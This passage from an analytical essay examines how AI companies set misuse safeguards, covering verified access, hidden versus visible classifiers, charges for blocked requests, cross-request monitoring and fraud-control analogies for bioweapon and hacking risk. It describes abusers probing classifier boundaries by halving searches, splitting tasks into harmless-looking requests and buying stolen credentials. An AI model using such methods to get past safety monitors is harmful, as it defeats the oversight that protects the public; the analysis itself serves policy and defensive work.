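These requirements are useful because they are hard to fake, although a patient criminal can also register a company and wait a year. The false positive rate doesn't include the burden on honest firms, just as it doesn't include Milli and colleagues' social burden. It leaves out work that a firm never tried because it couldn't get access.

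Anthropic softens the rules by giving applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request, and by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that nonprofits, local governments and open-source maintainers can ask OpenAI for access, training and technical help. This support should help people who defend their own systems more than new testing firms trying to compete.

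Criminals can also steal or buy a verified account. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key whose credentials can't be copied to another device, though they may also keep other passkeys for signing in. It also uses government identification and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys from 15 December. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day cycle works for another three and a half days on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft.

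None of this stops an approved user from selling access. If someone misuses a customer's approved credentials, OpenAI holds the customer liable for third parties' losses, without the usual limits on liability. An established bank has reason to fear that clause, but a shell company can escape it by disappearing. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

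Verification can still be worthwhile even if some criminals get verified. In the earlier example, answering the 6,000 verified requests remains better than refusing them until about 59 come from criminals, which is nearly 30% of all the criminals' requests. If each dangerous answer caused a million units of harm, even one request from a criminal would be too many.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

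Fable 5 launched with limits on some requests for help in developing AI models, and Anthropic didn't tell users when those limits applied. It argued that abusers find a hidden safeguard harder to probe, so it can be narrower. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An abuser who sees a block learns that the request was on the wrong side of a boundary.
2. By trying variations, the abuser can find a request that just gets through.
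3. To withstand this search, the operator has to block a wider band of requests, including more legitimate ones.
4. An abuser who can't tell when the safeguard has acted will search much less efficiently.

If all four are true, the operator can get the same protection from a hidden safeguard while affecting fewer honest users.

The first two are hard to dispute. If an abuser can vary a request in 1,000 steps from harmless to dangerous and learns the result of each attempt, they can find the boundary in about ten tries by repeatedly halving the range. The third is true if the operator insists on the same level of detection and has no better evidence. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, abusers lowered their scores by 1, and the operator had to flag 9.2% of legitimate items to keep catching 75% of abuse. If secrecy had limited the reduction to 0.5, the operator would have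 needed to flag only 3.4%.

The fourth premise is weakest when applied to AI development. Someone who asks for faster training code can run it and time it, or give another model the same task. One bad answer proves little, since models also make ordinary mistakes, but repeated tries would reveal a pattern. The people capable of building a frontier model are also the best able to spot that pattern, while a student is more likely to accept the poor answer.

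The conclusion also rests on the number of false positives and leaves out how much harm each one does. A programmer who sees a notice can use another tool, while one who doesn't may spend a day looking for a mistake in their own work. In the example, secrecy cuts false positives by a factor of 2.7, so honest users as a group are worse off if a hidden false positive does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a visible one. Users also can't report a block they don't know about, so the operator has less information for correcting the classifier.

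Hiding a safeguard can make users distrust even the answers it didn't affect. In July, users wrongly believed that Anthropic had quietly made Fable 5 less capable, a month after it had in fact hidden one set of limits.

Within days of the launch, Anthropic called its choice the wrong trade-off, made the safeguard visible and warned that it would produce more false positives. The warning suggests that Anthropic still thought visible safeguards were easier to probe but now gave more weight to users' need to know.

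Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now names the kinds of AI-development work involved, including infrastructure for training across many machines and the design of AI chips. It also lists this category among those with the lowest false positive rates as of September. Visibility may therefore have caused only a modest increase in false positives, though Anthropic gives no rates from before and after the change.

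### How much to explain

An operator can tell someone about a decision without revealing the rule behind it in enough detail to help an abuser. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the union's main law on online platforms, takes roughly this approach. A hosting service that restricts a user's content or account because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms has to give a specific statement of reasons. This covers demoting a post as well as deleting it. The statement must include:

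- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts behind it
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- which law or term the user broke
- how to challenge the decision.

The law doesn't require the service to publish its thresholds or the features its classifier uses. It also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content from the requirement to explain decisions. Without that exemption, a spammer with thousands of accounts could use the explanations to learn what the classifier catches.

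Article 17 probably doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal, because the company hasn't restricted anything the user published. Its principle is still relevant to Fable 5. When a company doesn't announce a limit, users don't get even the first item in a statement of reasons, the fact that a restriction exists, so they have nothing to challenge.

Banks keep less secret than Anthropic did at launch. A UK bank that delays a payment may withhold its reasons if it comes to suspect the customer, but the customer can see that the money hasn't arrived and can complain, call the bank or pay another way. The case for withholding the reason is much stronger than the case for hiding the delay, because a fraudster will notice the delay anyway.

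OpenAI handles failed Daybreak applications as the banks do. It tells applicants the result, but its support staff can't overturn it or give details of the checks behind it. This also affects people who did nothing wrong. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI apologised, withdrew access from the affected Blue users and invited them to reapply, with no promise of approval. Telling applicants that a passport photo was blurred would be safer than explaining which device signal looked suspicious, because it would help honest applicants while teaching fraudsters almost nothing.

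Even users who are told that a weaker model has answered may struggle to correct a mistaken switch, because Anthropic checks files, web search results and stored memory as well as the question. A sentence in an attached document can trigger the switch, so a user who rewrites only the question may trigger it again.

### Charging for blocked requests

An operator that lets users see when they are blocked can still make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to requests blocked in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where Anthropic's false positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free.

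Suppose users pay five cents for each blocked request. A biologist whose work triggers one mistaken block every working day would pay about a dollar a month, while an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts would pay $500. Having to pay $500 might deter a hobbyist, but not someone hoping for a $35,000 reward. The charge probably works best against people running very large numbers of automated attempts.

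The biologist may also have to pay for the weaker model's answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for part of the extra processing. This means the company earns money from its own mistakes. Limiting the charge to the categories with the fewest false positives reduces that problem, and refunding the charge when a reviewer finds that a block was wrong would reduce it further.

### Looking across requests without keeping the data

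An abuser can avoid both blocks and charges by splitting a task into requests that each look harmless. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to only 0.02%. If each request is independent evidence, ten from the same user multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%. A system that deletes each request after checking it could not check the ten together.

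Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* uses this problem to justify keeping records for 30 days, and adds that some attempted misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers. Many banks, hospitals and law firms understood the reasoning but couldn't easily let another company keep their records.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons. It sends any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider charges for storage. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system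 entered public beta in November. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

This arrangement could make false positives easier to correct. A bank's security team can find out in minutes whether a colleague had permission to test a server, while Anthropic might never be able to tell from the conversation. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now needs staff to review the alerts. If a company sends 500,000 requests a day and the software flags one in 10,000, its staff have 50 alerts to review each day, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each.

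The system is much weaker if the customer is the abuser, because the warning then goes to the abuser. Monitoring each customer's records separately would also miss an attack split between two companies. Anthropic limits the first risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, so the system's privacy depends on the same kind of vetting as verified access.

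## Whether lessons from fraud control hold for AI: labels, losses and substitutes

However carefully an AI company vets some users, it still has to decide how many honest requests to block from users it hasn't vetted. Payment firms face the same decision and settle it by comparing costs. McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* argues that "the optimal amount of fraud is greater than zero". Stopping the last few thieves would mean turning away too many customers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* extends the comparison to AI, arguing that controlling misuse is starting to look more like fraud prevention than like nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

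If that is right, AI companies should set their thresholds by expected cost, as fraud teams do. The advice assumes that:

- the operator eventually learns which items were abusive
- each loss is small enough to average out over many cases
- blocking an abuser prevents the harm.

These assumptions all roughly hold for card fraud, but each fails at least in part for biological weapons. Hacking is somewhere in between.

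### Letting some suspicious payments through

Cardholders' disputes reveal missed fraud only after a delay, and blocked payments never produce a dispute. Because of the delay, the payment company Stripe waited about 60 days before using payments to train its fraud model, according to Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

One shortcut is to label every blocked payment as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that the next model then learns from the previous one's false positives as if they were real fraud. Leaving blocked payments out of the training data can also make the next model worse. Manapat describes a model that did much worse than one built the same way a year earlier, because the earlier model had been blocking much of the fraud the new one needed to learn from.

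Stripe's solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then wait for disputes. Each of these payments represents 20 similar ones, so it gets a weight of 20. Manapat illustrates the method with invented numbers:

| Fraud score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Frauds observed | Weight | Estimated frauds | Estimated honest payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
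| Below 50, approved | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Above 50, normally blocked | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

The model's precision is 80%, and it detects 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The table also gives the false positive rate, 2.2% (20,000 of 910,000 honest payments).

To get these figures, the firm deliberately let 4,000 frauds through. It can reduce those losses by letting through more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. A payment with a 20% chance of getting through then has a weight of 5, and one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. Stripe found that a single payment with such a large weight could make its estimates jump. The method also requires independent events. A thief may try the same card ten times, so the firm should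 let through or block the whole session.

Manapat suggests treating the cost as a budget, for example $10,000 a month of fraud allowed on purpose. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes similar control groups, and ways to choose payments where a mistake would cost little or the model would learn the most. Insurers have a related problem when they decide which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always picking the most suspicious claims can stop a model from learning correctly, and considers picking claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be chosen.

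Stripe's *How we built it* says that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures are right, Stripe's precision can't be much above 50%, even if it catches every fraud.

### Nobody disputes a weapons request

If an AI company answered a random 5% of the requests that its biological weapons classifier flagged, it might help someone kill many people, and it would learn very little. No one would report the misuse the way a cardholder reports a fraudulent charge. A person who got a laboratory protocol might not use it for years, and investigators might never connect a later attack to the company's answer.

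Real attackers are probably also too rare to show up in a sample. If the company flagged a million requests a year and ten came from people planning an attack, the sample would have a 60% chance of containing none of the ten.

Companies can instead ask experts to read flagged requests without answering them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' judgements to fill in missing outcomes where those judgements are consistent. This could work well for deciding whether a request breaks a written policy. But experts may all agree that a question concerns a dangerous virus without knowing whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist asked it, so their labels don't provide the chance of harm that the cost rule requires.

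Appeals can reveal some false positives, though most people never appeal. Red-team tests, in which testers attack the system on purpose, measure how many known attacks it catches. Neither shows how many real attackers there are. Suppose a company knows that its classifier catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.05% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the classifier's precision is about 16%. If one in ten million is, precision is about 0.02%. The company could measure both error rates perfectly and still not know which precision figure was closer to the truth.

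The problem is less severe in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their chance of success and the harm each success does. For hacking, researchers can check all three against breach reports, records of software flaws and tests on simulated networks. For biological attacks, they can observe none of these, so expert discussion cannot show whether an estimate was right. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that variable biological data and the hands-on skill needed in a laboratory make it hard even to set a baseline.

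Researchers can test some of the steps separately. Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much people's laboratory skills improved when they had access to language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters with strong track records had predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak after seeing the results. The trial provides useful evidence about one step, but it can't measure how many people would try to cause an outbreak.

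AI companies could still copy Stripe's method where a mistake would do little harm. For example, if a cybersecurity classifier flags requests to debug ordinary web pages, the company could let a random sample of them through and have reviewers look at what happened later in each session.

### When deterrence makes a classifier look worse

Suppose a classifier raises 1,000 alarms a week, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. Its precision is 95%. Most abusers then realise they can't get through and give up, leaving 50 true alarms and 50 false ones a week. Precision has fallen to 50%, but the classifier blocks no more honest people than before, and there is much less abuse.

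Yeh, Lee and Pan, in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, describe how this can mislead a company. The three work at Persona, which checks identity documents for Anthropic. In their example, a new model for spotting stolen documents does very well in tests, and fraudsters stop using such documents within hours. Precision drops, so the company withdraws the model, and the fraudsters come back.

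The cost rule can lead to the same mistake. If a missed fraud cost 100, a false positive cost 10, and only three true alarms a week remained, the classifier would appear to save 300 a week and cost 500. If a firm switched it off for that reason, all 950 frauds might return, at a cost of 95,000 a week. An estimate of a classifier's savings has to include the abuse it deters.

Yeh and colleagues propose setting the threshold by the share of users the company is willing to reject by mistake. If the limit is 0.1% and a million people use the system, reviewers label cases from the highest score down until they find 1,000 mistaken rejections. The score at that point becomes the threshold. The company then tests the model on a collection of known attacks, including ones fraudsters have abandoned for now, and typically uses it if it catches at least 60% of them. The required share is 40% for a limit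 of 0.01% and 80% for a limit of 1%. Fraud is usually rare enough that reviewers need to label only a few thousand cases.

These measures don't get worse just because fraudsters give up. AI companies can use the same approach, and Anthropic does something similar by setting its classifiers to flag a fixed share of ordinary conversations. The approach works less well for biology, because reviewers can recognise a fake document more reliably than a dangerous person. Mistaken rejections also add up as a company deploys more models, so Persona periodically resets the combined system to its limit on them.

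Even a good test can't measure how many attackers an AI company has deterred. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, as evidence that they are safe. Similarly, a company that never catches anyone planning a biological attack doesn't know whether its classifier deterred attackers or there were none to deter.

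### A loss of one billion

Card fraud causes many separate losses, each no larger than the payment. A firm that loses 100 on each of 1,000 frauds can budget for next year's losses or insure against them. If the firm has set its threshold badly, it finds out within months and can change the threshold.

Now suppose a missed request could lead to a loss of one billion, while a false positive causes a loss of one. Under the cost rule, the company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the larger loss. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss from answering is 10, so the company should block. If it is one in ten billion, the expected loss is 0.10, so the company should answer.

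No classifier or expert can reliably distinguish those two probabilities. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion for some group of requests, a company would need to know the outcomes of about three billion of them, and none could have led to disaster. Even in fraud control, where teams see new examples all the time, Tax and colleagues consider it an open question how badly probability estimates can fail when fraudsters adapt.

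The company could try to estimate the total risk instead of the risk of each request. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow.

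Righetti assumed that AI would enable another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a loss equivalent to about $100 billion.

If safeguards removed all of that additional risk and each false positive cost $10, they would justify up to ten billion false positives a year. But Righetti's 90% range for total deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250, so the number of acceptable false positives is at least as uncertain. Righetti also notes that some researchers consider the whole discussion speculative, citing *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) among others.

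Surveys of experts give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). The 46 experts surveyed gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

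In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required firms that make DNA to check their customers and orders. This suggests safeguards could be very valuable, but the 0.4% estimate is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much a stricter classifier would add.

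Losses from hacking are usually closer to those from fraud. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 that show $16.6 billion in reported losses across 859,532 complaints, or about $19,000 per complaint. A company could put a loss of that size into the cost rule and get a usable threshold, but an attack that shut down a power grid would cause a far larger loss.

### Precaution and its price

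If nobody can calibrate the probabilities, a company could block anything that might be catastrophic. The cost rule partly supports this because it uses the average of the company's estimates. Suppose the company is 90% confident that a request has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing disaster, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in ten million. The average is about one in 100 million, ten times the threshold in the earlier example, so the company should block the request even though the true risk is probably far lower. Also, if an AI company's first mistake starts a pandemic, the company can't learn from it the way a payment firm can learn from its own.

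Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI applied its "High" risk classification to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices create biological threats.

A calculation designed for ordinary businesses also supports stronger protection in extreme cases. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most firms against paying for models that resist attack, because these tend to make more mistakes on legitimate items. If a standard model is right 95% of the time, 1% of items are attacks and all errors cost the same, a robust model is worthwhile only if it is right at least 94.05% of the time.

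A robust model can be worthwhile even when attacks are rare, if they do much more harm than other errors. Suppose one item in a million is an attack and robustness lowers accuracy by five percentage points. By Raff and colleagues' formula, leaving out training costs, the robust model is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 56,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Few shops face a ratio that high, but it is far lower than a billion.

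However, the loss from a false positive may be much greater than one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how AI can speed up biological discovery and improve public health. If one block in a million prevented a medical advance worth a billion, the average loss per block would be at least 1,000, and the threshold would rise from one in a billion to one in a million. The chance that a block prevents such an advance is no easier to measure than the chance of an attack, and the deaths of people waiting for a vaccine are as permanent as deaths in an attack.

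Defenders of computer systems can make a similar argument. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing whole topics is not good enough. If a model refuses to help a hospital find a flaw in its network, a criminal may find the flaw before the hospital does.

The case for precaution is therefore strongest when honest users lose little. A narrow block on instructions for making a known pathogen, with an exception for verified laboratories, might do almost no harm to medicine. Blocking nearly all biology questions is much harder to justify as a precaution, because the lost research could itself be a very large harm.

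### When the abuser can go elsewhere

A shop that turns away a thief avoids a loss even if the thief robs the shop next door. When an AI company blocks requests to protect the public, it prevents no harm if the abuser gets equally good help from another model, and the blocking still inconveniences honest users.

The cost rule can account for this by multiplying the loss *L* by *r*, the share of the harm that a block prevents. The threshold becomes *c* / (*r* × *L* + *c*). Repeated attempts also lower *r*. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an abuser who makes ten has a 40% chance of getting through at least once.

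| Situation | Harm prevented (*r*) | Threshold if *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 10 | Threshold if *L* = 1 billion and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers have no alternative | 100% | 1% | 1 in a billion |
| 90% get the same help elsewhere | 10% | 9% | 1 in 100 million |
| 90% go elsewhere, 40% of the rest succeed by retrying | 6% | 14% | 1 in 60 million |
| 99.9% get the same help elsewhere | 0.1% | 91% | 1 in a million |

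Blocking moderately harmful uses can be pointless, even where it would otherwise be reasonable, if abusers have substitutes. The threshold for blocking stays extremely low when the potential loss is catastrophic, unless almost every abuser has an equally good alternative.

There is good evidence that abusers blocked by one model often have alternatives. In Anthropic's own tests, other models could do what the June bypass got Fable 5 to do. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of getting past leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, so a blocked abuser could look for an easier model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on questions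 about practical biology.

People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. The developer also can't count how often misuse happens, because it can't see what people do with their own copies (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

But less sophisticated users are also a concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many people lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. The largest open-weight models also take expertise and money to run and retrain. A novice, whom AI might help most, may therefore have fewer alternatives than a government laboratory, at least until someone offers a copy without safeguards online. An AI company would need a different *r* for each kind of abuser, and it usually doesn't know which kind it faces.

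### Capabilities found only at the frontier

The substitutes argument fails when only the newest models can do something dangerous. Blocking access to that capability prevents much more harm, at least for a while. Researchers disagree about how long that can last and what the time should be used for.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into AI systems. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that these measures may have some place but thinks they can't work indefinitely. Once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

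Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or secure power grids. If misuse of a new capability would cause 100 units of harm a year, safeguards that delay it by two years prevent 200 units. If society also uses those years to build defences that halve the harm over the following decade, it prevents another 500. The number of false positives worth accepting from a safeguard therefore depends partly on what people outside the AI company do during the delay.

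This gives AI companies a reason to set a wide safety margin when a model is far ahead of its rivals and to narrow it as others catch up. Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to build the defences.

Narrowing the margin as rivals catch up can also increase total harm if every company does it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and blocking a certain kind of request prevents 1,000 units of harm only if both do it. Each company's false positives cause 100 units of harm. A company that blocks alone causes 100 units and prevents none, but if both block, they cause 200 in total and prevent 1,000.

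Anterola and colleagues worry about this kind of race to the bottom and propose minimum standards that outsiders could check. They worked through how to set a standard for cyberattacks, using assumed values for many of the inputs, but found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.
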